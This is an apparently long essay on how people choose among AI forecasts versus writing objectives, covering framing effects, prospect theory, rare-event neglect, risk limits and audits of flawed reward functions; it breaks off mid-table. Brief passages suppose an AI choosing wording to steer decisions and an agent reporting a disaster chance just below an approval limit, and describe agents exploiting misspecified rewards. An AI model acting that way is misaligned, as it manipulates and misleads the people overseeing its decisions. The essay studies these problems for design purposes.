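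In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated the survey with 206 people and asked those who gave this reason what they meant. Of those who gave it as their main reason, 74 percent said that not knowing the result made it hard to tell which option was best. It is therefore reasonable to explain a forecast again when someone has low confidence, but a confident reader may still have misread it.

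### Charts that help

People make better decisions with some charts of a distribution than with others. A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as equally likely dots, so readers can count dots instead of judging areas. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, had people decide when to leave for a bus and paid them according to the result. People who saw a plot with 50 dots earned on average 97 percent of what perfect decisions would have earned, and their decisions were more consistent than those of people who saw only a single predicted arrival time. They also earned 5 percentage points more than that group, so the plot removed more than half of the shortfall. Curves showing the cumulative probability worked nearly as well, and both displays beat written descriptions of the uncertainty.

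A bus forecast has only one dimension. A chart with 50 dots also can't show a chance smaller than 2 percent, so Policy B's 1 percent chance of a loss would either disappear or look twice as likely as it is.

Hypothetical outcome plots animate one possible outcome after another, so a viewer can see how often something happens and which things happen together. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering* that people judged relations between two or three quantities much more accurately with these plots. With a single quantity, the animation usually made little difference. The plots are therefore promising for outcomes with several parts, where separate charts hide the connections. But somebody who watches 20 frames of policy B has an 82 percent chance of never seeing the loss.

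*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2021) compared intervals, density curves, dotplots and animations, each with and without a mark for the mean. The designs that led to the most accurate estimates did not lead to the best decisions. Many people switched strategies partway through or missed the best one. Marking the mean also made people pay slightly less attention to the uncertainty. If an AI shows people the average of each distribution, they may therefore compare the averages and ignore the rest, even though having the AI calculate averages for them seems sensible.

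### Choosing among retirement incomes

Studies of retirement saving come closest to the menu design, because people choose between actions by looking at forecasts of each one's outcomes. In *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?*, Benartzi and Thaler (2002) showed savers the ranges of retirement income they could expect from two portfolios, the one they had chosen and the median one among their peers. Most preferred the median portfolio to their own.

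This result supports menus in one respect. The savers had chosen their investments without a clear picture of the outcomes, and many wanted something else once they saw the forecasts. An objective based on their original portfolios would have misrepresented what many of them wanted.

But Benartzi and Thaler also found signs that people had no firm preferences. People's choice between two portfolios depended partly on what else was on the list, because they were drawn to the middle option. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the choice by adding an option that nobody will take.

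*Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products* (Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe, 2008) took a more active approach by having savers build the distribution they want. Using software called the distribution builder, a saver arranges 100 markers on a scale of possible retirement incomes. Each marker is equally likely to represent the income she will get. Her budget is too limited to move every marker to the top, so she has to give up some of the best results to improve the worst. Goldstein and colleagues found that people's distributions were reasonably reliable and helped to predict other choices they made.

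The two studies are compatible if people work out their preferences while they choose, as the survey of decision support in the first section also suggested. Someone who spends time trading good results against bad ones may arrive at a view she can stand by, while someone who looks quickly at three options can be swayed by the list. The distribution builder also combines the two designs, because the saver states what she wants before any search for investments but states it as a distribution instead of a utility function.

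### Outcomes with many parts

Retirement income is a single number that everyone wants more of, whereas a decision about a hospital or a power grid involves deaths, money, delays and fairness, each of which may affect how much the others matter. None of these experiments had people choose between distributions of such combined outcomes when the consequences were serious. Physicians who compare radiation treatments using dose charts come closer, but those charts show the planned doses rather than the full distribution of what may happen to the patient.

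For larger menus, an AI would probably have to write the summaries. Language models already do some of this work in the tools developers use to collect human feedback. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes one that uses a model to break two long answers into separate claims and link the similar ones, so that people can compare the answers point by point. Another tool arranges a simulated agent's behaviors in a tree and lets people compare whole groups at a time. Shi suggests future research on using models to summarize long outputs and point out possible problems.

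Such summaries could mislead even if the probabilities were honest. A scoring rule rewards a predictor for the probabilities it reports, but it doesn't determine which ten numbers out of a thousand a person sees. In the example of the ten harms, a summary could truthfully give the chance of each one and never mention that they all happen together. A second AI could check for such omissions, but it would need some idea of what the reader cares about.

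Researchers could test this with Enke and Shubatt's method. They could give participants a formula for how much each combination of results is worth, show them AI-written summaries of several forecasts and pay them for picking the best action. Because the researchers would know the right answer, they could measure how much value people lose when they rely on the summary, and how much of that loss a second AI prevents. But the test wouldn't show how well people choose without a formula, which is the situation menus are for.

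## Framing effects and the neglect of rare outcomes

People may choose differently when the same outcomes and probabilities are described in different words, which psychologists call a framing effect. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known example. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain program. Another 155 people read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent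 of this group chose the certain program.

Either version could appear on an honest menu, and a scoring rule would reward both equally.

### How large the effect is

Later studies found the effect very consistently, though it was mostly smaller than that 50-point difference. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples and found the same pattern. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to a change from 36 to 64 percent. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size.

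Kühberger also reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that closely resemble the disease problem. On average, 63 percent of people chose the certain option when they read about gains, and 41 percent when they read about losses. A more recent project by DeKay and colleagues varied the amounts, the probabilities and whether human lives, animals, crops or money were at stake. Changing the wording from losses to gains raised the share of people who chose the certain option by about 26 percentage points on average.

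Choosing expert readers may not help much. Kühberger reports that skill with numbers makes little difference, and Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Moral judgments are also susceptible to framing. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.5 standard deviations, although there were signs that experiments that found an effect were more likely to be published.

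A committee vote can increase the effect of framing. Majority voting reduces random errors, as the previous section explained, but framing pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose each member of a committee of five has a 63 percent chance of choosing the program with the certain outcome under one wording and a 37 percent chance under the other. If they decide independently, the majority will choose that program 73 percent of the time under the first wording and 27 percent under the second. The vote widens the difference from 26 percentage points to more than 45.

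The disease problem has no right answer, since a reasonable person could prefer either program. Tversky and Kahneman note that people want their preferences not to depend on the wording, but often don't know which preference to give up. In another of their problems, however, the common answer is clearly a mistake. People made two choices on the same page:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of $1,000
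- a certain loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

Of 150 people, 73 percent chose the certain gain and the risky loss, while 3 percent chose the risky gain and the certain loss. Combined, the first pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The second gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the two pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one. In a version with smaller amounts and real payments, 60 percent still chose the worse pair.

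Someone who chooses from menus one decision at a time can make the same mistake. An AI could combine the options from separate decisions before displaying them, but someone first has to decide which decisions to group together.

### How a 1 percent chance comes to weigh 4 percent

Prospect theory explains these reversals with two functions. People judge each result as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and a value function *v* gives the importance of that gain or loss to them. A weighting function *w* then takes the place of the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated both functions from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median value function was

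*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25(−*x*)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each additional dollar matter slightly less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss hurt more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The weighting function was

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*),

where *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

In the disease problem, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 200^0.88, or about 106, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of about 94. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain program has a value of about −439 and the gamble about −353. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose the certain program when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

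For a 1 percent chance of a loss, the weight is

0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.040,

so the loss counts as if its probability were 4 percent. A chance of one in a thousand gets a weight of about 0.8 percent. Making the loss ten times less likely therefore reduces its weight by a factor of less than five, so people give a safer option less credit than it deserves.

In the earlier example, policy A gives a certain 50, while policy B has a 99 percent chance of giving 60 and a 1 percent chance of losing *L*. If these are amounts of money, someone who compares averages chooses B whenever *L* is below 940. For someone with the median student's functions, the limit is much lower and depends on the reference point.

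| Reference point | Policy A | Policy B | B wins if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting nothing | A certain gain of 50 | Probably a gain of 60, but possibly a loss of *L* | 38 |
| A's certain 50 | No change | Probably a gain of 10, but possibly a loss of *L* + 50 | 90 |
| B's usual 60 | A certain loss of 10 | Probably no change, but possibly a loss of *L* + 60 | 331 |

Whoever writes the menu can suggest any of these reference points without saying anything false. The limit in the first row is very low partly because B's main attraction, a 99 percent chance of 60, gets a weight of only 0.91.

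These figures are rough. Tversky and Kahneman say that the weighting formula fits well for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, which excludes 1 percent. In their raw data, the median student considered a 1 percent chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3 for certain, which is 1.5 times the average loss, and a 1 percent chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, which is 3.5 times the average loss. The formula predicts about 2.5 times for both.

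Larger studies support the general shape of the functions. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) covers 812 estimates from 166 papers. The expected pattern appeared on average, but the results also depended on how researchers asked the questions. Brown, Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates of loss aversion and found a mean of 1.955. Using that figure instead of 2.25 raises the limit in the first row of the table from 38 to about 45, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value.

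### When people learn from samples

People who learn about a risk by experience tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave six problems to 100 students. Half read the outcomes and probabilities of each option. The others had two buttons, each of which produced a random result from one option, and could press them as often as they liked before making the choice that counted.

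In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the probabilities, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who sampled outcomes by pressing buttons. The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems, and the direction of the difference in every problem suggests that people who sample give rare events too little weight.

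The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem. With so few draws, most people see a rare event less often than its probability implies, and 78 percent of these students did. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option where the rare event has a probability of 0.1. About 285 of them will see it exactly twice, the expected number, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never.

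The distortion is greater for rarer events. As we saw with policy B, a 1 percent event is missing from 20 draws 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰) and from 100 draws 37 percent of the time. If it appears once in 20 draws, it looks like a 5 percent risk, five times the real one. A person needs 299 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once, and 2,995 draws if its probability is one in a thousand.

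Experience can mislead professionals in the same way. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A parent may read that figure, but a doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children has an 87 percent chance of never having seen such a seizure. The two may disagree about the vaccine even though both are well informed.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average difference between people who read descriptions of the options and people who sampled their outcomes was 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another, so the 36-point difference in the original experiment was unusually large. When one option was safe, the difference was about 20 points, and it was larger for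 rarer events. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on the first measure and was much smaller on the second. The result for two risky options matters for menus because most comparisons in them are of that kind.

Small samples explain much of the difference. People drew a median of 20 times, and in 36 percent of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. But Wulff and colleagues still found a difference across 3,681 cases where the frequency a person saw was within a tenth of the true probability, so part of it seems to come from how people use the information.

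Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues disagree in *The reversed description-experience gap*. In two reanalyses and three new experiments, they found that the gap reversed once they controlled for biases in the samples. The type of problem may explain some of the disagreement, because Glöckner and colleagues' work supplied many of the choices between two risky options in Wulff and colleagues' data. Both groups agree that small samples mislead people, which is also the problem a menu designer can most easily fix.

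### Dropping a risk altogether

Some readers may treat a small probability as zero. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people simplify options before evaluating them, for example by discarding parts that seem negligible, and say that the weighting function is not well-behaved near 0 and 1. One reader might therefore give a 1 percent chance of a loss a weight of 5 percent, while another ignores it. If a quarter of readers ignore it and the rest give it 5 percent, the average weight is 3.75 percent, which no reader uses.

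This describes how people simplify but doesn't specify where the threshold lies. A threshold would make choices depend on how a menu groups risks. Suppose a reader ignores anything below 2 percent. She will ignore a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, but not the 26 percent chance of at least one flood in 30 years. If a menu splits a 1 percent risk of policy B's loss into ten separate causes of 0.1 percent each, she ignores all of them. A reader who weighs each cause separately by the 1992 formula gives them a total weight of more than 8 percent, about twice the weight of a single 1 percent risk.

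People's attitudes to insurance suggest that they value zero risk for its own sake. Tversky and Kahneman report that people think insurance that halves the chance of a loss is worth less than half the price of insurance that eliminates it. In another study they cite, a vaccine reduced the chance of a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People found it more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common viruses than when it was described as working in half of all cases.

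Tversky and Kahneman argue that the feeling of safety in such cases is an illusion, since no insurance covers everything. A policy that covers fire but not flood eliminates one risk, yet only reduces the overall chance of losing the house. Someone could likewise make a menu option look completely safe by naming the one hazard it removes.

### What the designer of a menu controls

Suppose the loss in policy B is 500, so B averages 54.4, while A yields 50. If the menu shows 20 sampled scenarios for each policy, all 20 of B's will most likely show 60. Nearly anyone would then take B, even if the loss were a million. If the menu instead lists the probabilities in a table, someone with the median student's functions will take A, whichever of the three reference points she uses. The designer therefore in effect makes the choice by picking the format, even though both menus are accurate.

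Showing every committee member the same scenarios also makes it more likely that they all miss the loss. If ten members watch the same 20 scenarios, the chance of this is 82 percent. If each member watches a separately drawn set of 20, the chance falls to 13 percent, and anyone who sees the loss can tell the others.

Descriptions of plans with several stages can mislead people too. Tversky and Kahneman described a game in which players had a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game began, players had to choose between a certain $30 and an 80 percent chance of $45 if they reached that stage, and 74 percent chose the $30. Other people saw the same game as a single choice between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and only 42 percent of them chose the $30. A menu could create the same false certainty if its predictions assume that the first phase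 of a project succeeds.

People with a stake in a decision already use framing to influence it. Tversky and Kahneman recount that when shops were going to pass on the cost of credit card payments, the card industry asked them to call the price difference a cash discount instead of a card surcharge. In experiments, people were more willing to accept a certain loss when it was described as an insurance premium. An AI with a stake in the decision could learn to choose its words in the same way.

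### When an AI writes the descriptions

AI systems can also change the framing without any incentive to do so. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared news interviews and Amazon reviews with summaries of them by several language models. Most models changed the framing in 14.5 to 16 percent of cases, while Phi-3-mini, a small model, did so in 34.5 percent. For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

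If 15 percent of summaries accidentally change the framing, and each change shifts 26 percent of readers, very roughly 4 percent of choices will be different. That estimate is probably too high for these models, because the shift from positive to neutral is milder than the shift from lives saved to lives lost. The models are also old, and newer ones may summarize more faithfully. Deliberate framing is a bigger concern, since a system that chose its wording to get a particular decision could produce the full effect every time.

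These summaries don't show how many people would have chosen differently. Researchers could measure this by having an AI write two truthful descriptions of the same forecast, one favorable to each option, and counting how many people switch options.

### The author of an objective faces the same problem

Writing an objective avoids some of these errors. If the objective is a formula that includes the loss, the AI counts a 1 percent chance as exactly 1 percent, and the wording doesn't affect its calculation. An AI that evaluates whole plans also combines separate choices correctly, so it won't choose the pair that is $10 worse.

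But the author is also a person, and she has to choose reference points when she writes the formula. Suppose she wants an objective for epidemics in which each additional death or survivor counts for slightly less than the last, so she uses square roots. If she counts lives saved, the certain program scores √200, about 14.1, and the gamble averages about 8.2, so the AI picks the certain program. If she counts deaths, the certain program scores −√400, which is −20, and the gamble averages about −16.3, so the AI picks the gamble. She may not notice that she has made a choice, since both formulas look like reasonable ways to value lives.

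Framing can also affect the numbers she puts in. Suppose she picks the loss that would make policies A and B equally attractive and gives it a utility of −940. An author with the median student's functions would pick a loss of 38 if she compared everything with getting nothing, and a loss of 331 if she thought of 60 as normal. The first answer would make the AI treat a loss of 38 as a disaster in every later decision.

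She has more chances to catch the mistake than someone choosing from a menu, because she can try several wordings before the AI acts. But if she leaves the loss out entirely, she won't see it in the AI's calculation, whereas an accurate table would at least list it. Some designers of driving software include a penalty for collisions but set it far too low, as the next section describes.

Objectives written in prose are less protected from framing because a language model has to interpret them. According to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that GPT-3 showed a framing effect on classic problems. The paper describes a stricter test for newer models, in which a model chooses which of seven information cards to read before it decides. The threshold for the difference between the gain and loss wordings is 10 percentage points.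 Developers could use a test like this on any model that applies a written objective or summarizes forecasts for a menu.

An author who drafts with AI help may also end up with a statement that doesn't express her view. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) studied essays on whether money buys happiness and found that the share that took no side was 69 percent higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had no access to one. A drafting assistant with the same tendency might replace a clear statement about how much risk to accept with a vague call for balance. The AI that applies the objective would then have to decide what the balance is.

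### Showing both descriptions

The simplest remedy is to describe each outcome in both frames. Kühberger describes an experiment by Druckman in which the framing effect disappeared when people were told both that 200 people would be saved under the certain program and that 400 would die. Kühberger calls this evidence preliminary and notes that we don't know why it worked. It may have helped that people saw both wordings, or just that they saw both numbers, since the usual version gives only the number saved or the number who die.

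Showing both frames doesn't tell people which program is better. Showing every frame also gets harder when there are more than two sensible reference points, as with policies A and B. A menu could compare the options with two or three baselines, such as doing nothing and continuing the present policy. The baselines should be the same for every option, because describing one option as a gain and another as a loss would bring the problem back.

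Another approach is to ask each question twice, with different wordings, and look for contradictions. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who discover that their preference depends on the wording normally reconsider it, even if they have no easy way to decide which preference to keep. A person using Hudson's search through a million actions would then need about 40 comparisons instead of 20. She could save time by repeating only the last few, where the remaining actions are probably close in value and the wording is most likely to determine her choice.

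### Reporting rare outcomes separately

A designer can always include the disaster in the sample and label it with its probability. For policy B, the menu could show 19 ordinary scenarios and one loss, and state that the loss occurs once in 100 cases. This removes the 82 percent chance that 20 random scenarios would omit the loss. But the reader may then give the loss too much weight, either because one scenario in 20 looks like 5 percent or because people tend to overweight small stated probabilities.

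Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience two powerful but imperfect teachers of risk. Because the two tend to produce opposite errors, using both seems sensible. For a 1% chance of loss, a menu could state the probability and also show 100 scenarios, exactly one of which contains the loss. But we can't assume the errors will cancel. Wulff and colleagues found that even people who saw nearly the right frequencies chose differently from people who read the probabilities, and we can't tell from either group's choices how much weight the loss deserves.

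Stating the chance over a realistic number of decisions would also help. Policy B has a 1 percent chance of the loss if chosen once, and a 63 percent chance of at least one loss if chosen a hundred times. Readers who would dismiss the first figure may take the second seriously. The designer has to pick a number of decisions that fits the reader's situation, since a large enough number makes almost any risk look certain.

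### Removing dangerous options before anyone chooses

People could also agree on a written limit for the probability of disaster and have the software remove every option that exceeds it. The regulator in an earlier section applied a limit of 0.5 percent while she was choosing. If the software applies the limit first, nobody can make a more dangerous option attractive by describing it well, because the person choosing never sees that option. That person also no longer has to decide how much worse a 1 percent chance of disaster is than a 0.1 percent chance, a judgment that people make badly.

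This combines the two designs, since the limit is a small written objective and people still choose freely among the remaining options. The argument for it relies on the experiments above, which did not test the method itself, and the details need some care.

Limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. With 200 decisions a year, each with a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster within the year. To keep the yearly chance at 1 percent, the limit for each decision would have to be about one in 20,000. Such a limit is hard to verify from past decisions. It takes 598 decisions without a disaster to justify 95 percent confidence that the probability is below 0.5 percent, and about 60,000 to justify the same confidence that it is below one in 20,000. In practice, the software would have to rely on the predictor's estimate or on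 a model of how disasters happen.

The limit can also remove good options. If policy B's loss is 500 and 500 counts as a disaster, the 0.5 percent limit removes B, even though B averages 4.4 more than A. The limit rejects an option with a 0.51 percent chance of disaster, however large its benefits, but allows one with a 0.49 percent chance. An agent seeking approval for its plan therefore has a strong reason to report a chance of disaster just below the limit, as in Lovén and colleagues' model.

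The definition of a disaster can by itself determine which program is chosen. Suppose officials facing the disease from the first example allow at most a 10 percent chance of disaster. If a disaster means at least 500 deaths, the software removes the gamble, which has a two-thirds chance of killing everyone, and leaves the certain program. If it means at least 300 deaths, both programs exceed the limit, because the certain one always leads to 400 deaths. The officials then need a rule for when no program meets the limit, and if they choose the program with the lowest chance of disaster, they get the gamble. They can settle the definition before they know which programs are available, and they could test it with results described both as lives saved and as lives lost.

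## How far written objectives depart from what their authors want

Many published objectives contain errors much larger than the distortions that framing can cause. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving and examined ten of the reward functions closely. Only one of the ten papers fully described the problem its car had to solve, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the other teams for the missing details.

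They were able to score nine of the ten reward functions on two simple events. In one, the car crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. (One of the seven came from a paper about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

The paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator, contains one of the seven. Its car gains one point for each meter of progress and loses 0.00002 points for a crash with maximum damage, a loss it makes up by driving a fiftieth of a millimeter. Knox and colleagues estimate that a one-kilometer trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 501, while staying parked scores 0. A car that maximizes this score would still avoid crashes where it could, because a crash ends the trip and a complete trip scores 1,003. But it would always choose a risky trip over staying parked,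 even if it was certain to crash halfway.

### The odds that an objective accepts

The other two reward functions rank the crash below staying parked, so finding out whether they are strict enough takes a finer test. Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success *p* at which an objective rates driving and staying parked as equal:

*G*(parked) = *p* *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) *G*(crash).

They call this the indifference point. Suppose an objective gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Then 0 = 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*), so *p* is 5/6, and an AI that maximizes this objective will drive as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. To compare objectives with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert *p* into a distance:

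kilometers per collision = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × trip length.

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of successful trips per crash, here 5, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. With 10 km trips, a collision every 55 km is acceptable under the objective.

An author could easily read the numbers 10, 0 and −50 and see nothing wrong, because they rank the three results correctly. The flaw appears when someone turns the objective into a choice between lotteries, such as leaving the car parked or taking a trip with a one in six chance of a crash. Even people who compare distributions badly will reject that trip.

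Choosing the right penalty is harder. If the author would accept one collision per 500,000 km, or 50,000 trips, she needs a penalty of about 500,000, which is ten thousand times the one she wrote. To choose that figure, she has to judge how a risk of one in 50,000 differs from one in 500,000, and people are bad at such judgments. The test is therefore more reliable for detecting gross errors than for finding the right number.

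The audit found large errors. The stricter of the two remaining objectives subtracts 1,000(*v*² + 0.5) points for a collision at *v* meters per second, and 0.1 points for every tenth of a second that passes. A crash halfway scores about −2,342, staying parked until time runs out scores −120, and a successful trip scores −31. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same average score when 96% of trips succeed, or about 25 successful trips for each crash. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash, which omits the effect of speed, but their indifference point follows from −2,342.) Because the trips are only about 40 meters long, the break-even rate is one collision every 1.02 km. Under the other objective, it is one every 0.11 km.

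Knox and colleagues compared these distances with a rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest of the nine objectives, a crash rate about 2,000 times that driver's was acceptable.

These estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and the figures for human drivers count only crashes reported to the police, but even a tenfold error wouldn't change the conclusion. A better defense of the researchers is that they were training cars, mostly in simulators, and had a practical reason to keep penalties low. If the penalty for a crash is too high, a car that still drives badly learns to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its real value as the car improves. That requires writing down the real value separately, which the researchers generally didn't do.

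### Missing outcomes and rewards for means

Some objectives leave out outcomes that matter. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving objective might need to cover, including fuel, traffic law and passengers' experience. If the objective rewards progress and ignores passengers, the AI has no reason to brake gently. Adding a missing outcome doesn't always help, because the author may measure it badly. Suppose the objective rewards the share of the route that a taxi completes. One service drops every passenger off halfway, and another cancels half its trips in advance and completes the rest. Both average half a route, so the objective rates them equally, though most passengers would much prefer the second. A table of the two services' outcomes would make the difference obvious.

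In at least 13 of the 19 papers, authors also rewarded behavior that usually accompanies good results, for example by giving points for staying near the center of the lane or penalizing lane changes. Researchers call this reward shaping and use it because an AI learns slowly if it earns nothing until it reaches its destination. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

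An author can give such hints safely by assigning a number Φ(*s*) to every situation *s* and adding *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward whenever the car moves from *s* to *s*′, where *γ* is the discount factor. Over a long run the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting point, which is the same whatever the car does, so the hints can't change which policy is best. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

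A small bonus can ruin the result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. We can illustrate it with an agent that waits in a common state, where it has a 1 percent chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state. The agent loses 1 point in the intermediate state, which leads to a goal worth 100 points, and then it returns to the common state. An agent that always moves on to the goal gains an average of 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

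If the author scores the intermediate state as 5 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal, the agent can collect 5 points per step by staying there forever but only about 1.03 per step by moving on. By the author's real standard, staying there loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat the means any number of times.

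Learning the objective from people's choices may not avoid this error. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for her health. The standard learning method assumes that she compares only the rewards within each option, so it infers that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with the future in mind, the method learns each state's long-term value instead of its reward. In the three-state example, this again leads to the worst policy.

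### Tuning by trial and error

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car with it, watched the car drive, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. This probably catches the most obvious mistakes, which may be why the audit found no catastrophic loopholes in the cars' behavior, but it can't catch those that matter only in situations the team never tried.

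Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people write objectives for an hour each. Most were graduate students who had used or studied reinforcement learning. Participants had to train an agent on a small grid to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The agent could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty. At each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and then had to go to the water to drink. Participants wrote an objective by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A score of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have stated the task exactly, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it.

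Even so, 53 percent of the participants submitted an objective that failed to express the task. In at least some layouts of the grid, the best policy under these objectives left the agent hungry more often than necessary. When the food and water were in neighboring corners, 83 percent of the objectives worked, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that most participants (83 percent) rated how good each situation seemed, not realizing that the AI adds the numbers up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers look sensible as ratings, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever. The AI keeps getting 0.3 for being only hungry, and going to the food risks becoming thirsty too, which scores −1.

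This weakens one of the arguments for writing objectives, that people find it easier to rate single outcomes than to compare distributions. But the participants rated moments rather than whole outcomes, so the experiment counts more against reward functions that score each step than against utility functions that score a whole trip or a whole life.

Trial and error also tied the objectives to particular algorithms, so an objective tuned until it works may stop working when the learning method changes. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several objectives and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had already tried another objective that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, the rankings of 5,196 reward functions by their results were nearly unrelated across discount factors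 (correlations of 0.04 to 0.12).

Participants had only an hour, and Booth and colleagues paid a bonus for the best agents rather than the most faithful objectives, so some participants may have been trying mainly to speed up learning. Although the task didn't need shaping, 97 percent of participants used it. But people also work this way outside the experiment. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

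Better test cases would help designers fix objectives that work only in easy layouts. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) introduces software that looks for situations where the current objective may produce the wrong behavior and shows them to the designer, who then revises the objective.

### Comparing rankings

An author can also check an objective before anyone trains an AI with it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is one possible course of events, such as a single drive. A person ranks several trajectories, or lotteries over trajectories, and the coefficient measures how well her ranking agrees with the one the objective implies:

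*σ* = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀)).

*P* is the number of pairs that she and the objective rank the same way, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite ways. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the objective, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in her ranking. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with an objective that gives 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a lottery with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash, which has an average score of 4. The objective therefore ranks the lottery above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The objective and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

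The result depends heavily on which items the author ranks. Without the lottery, the objective would score 1, because it puts success, parking and crashing in the right order. With the lottery, she could reach 1 by raising the penalty from 50 to 91, since the lottery then averages −0.1. An AI that maximized the new objective would still accept a crash risk of almost one in ten. To detect a penalty that is too low, she has to rank lotteries with risks close to the ones she is willing to take. The coefficient also doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. An objective that ranked parking above a successful trip and was otherwise correct would get the same 0.67, although it would only keep the car parked.

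Muslimani and colleagues tested with 11 practitioners whether the coefficient helps people choose between objectives for the hunger task. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then picked the better of two reward functions several times, with different kinds of help.

| What participants saw | Picked the better objective | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
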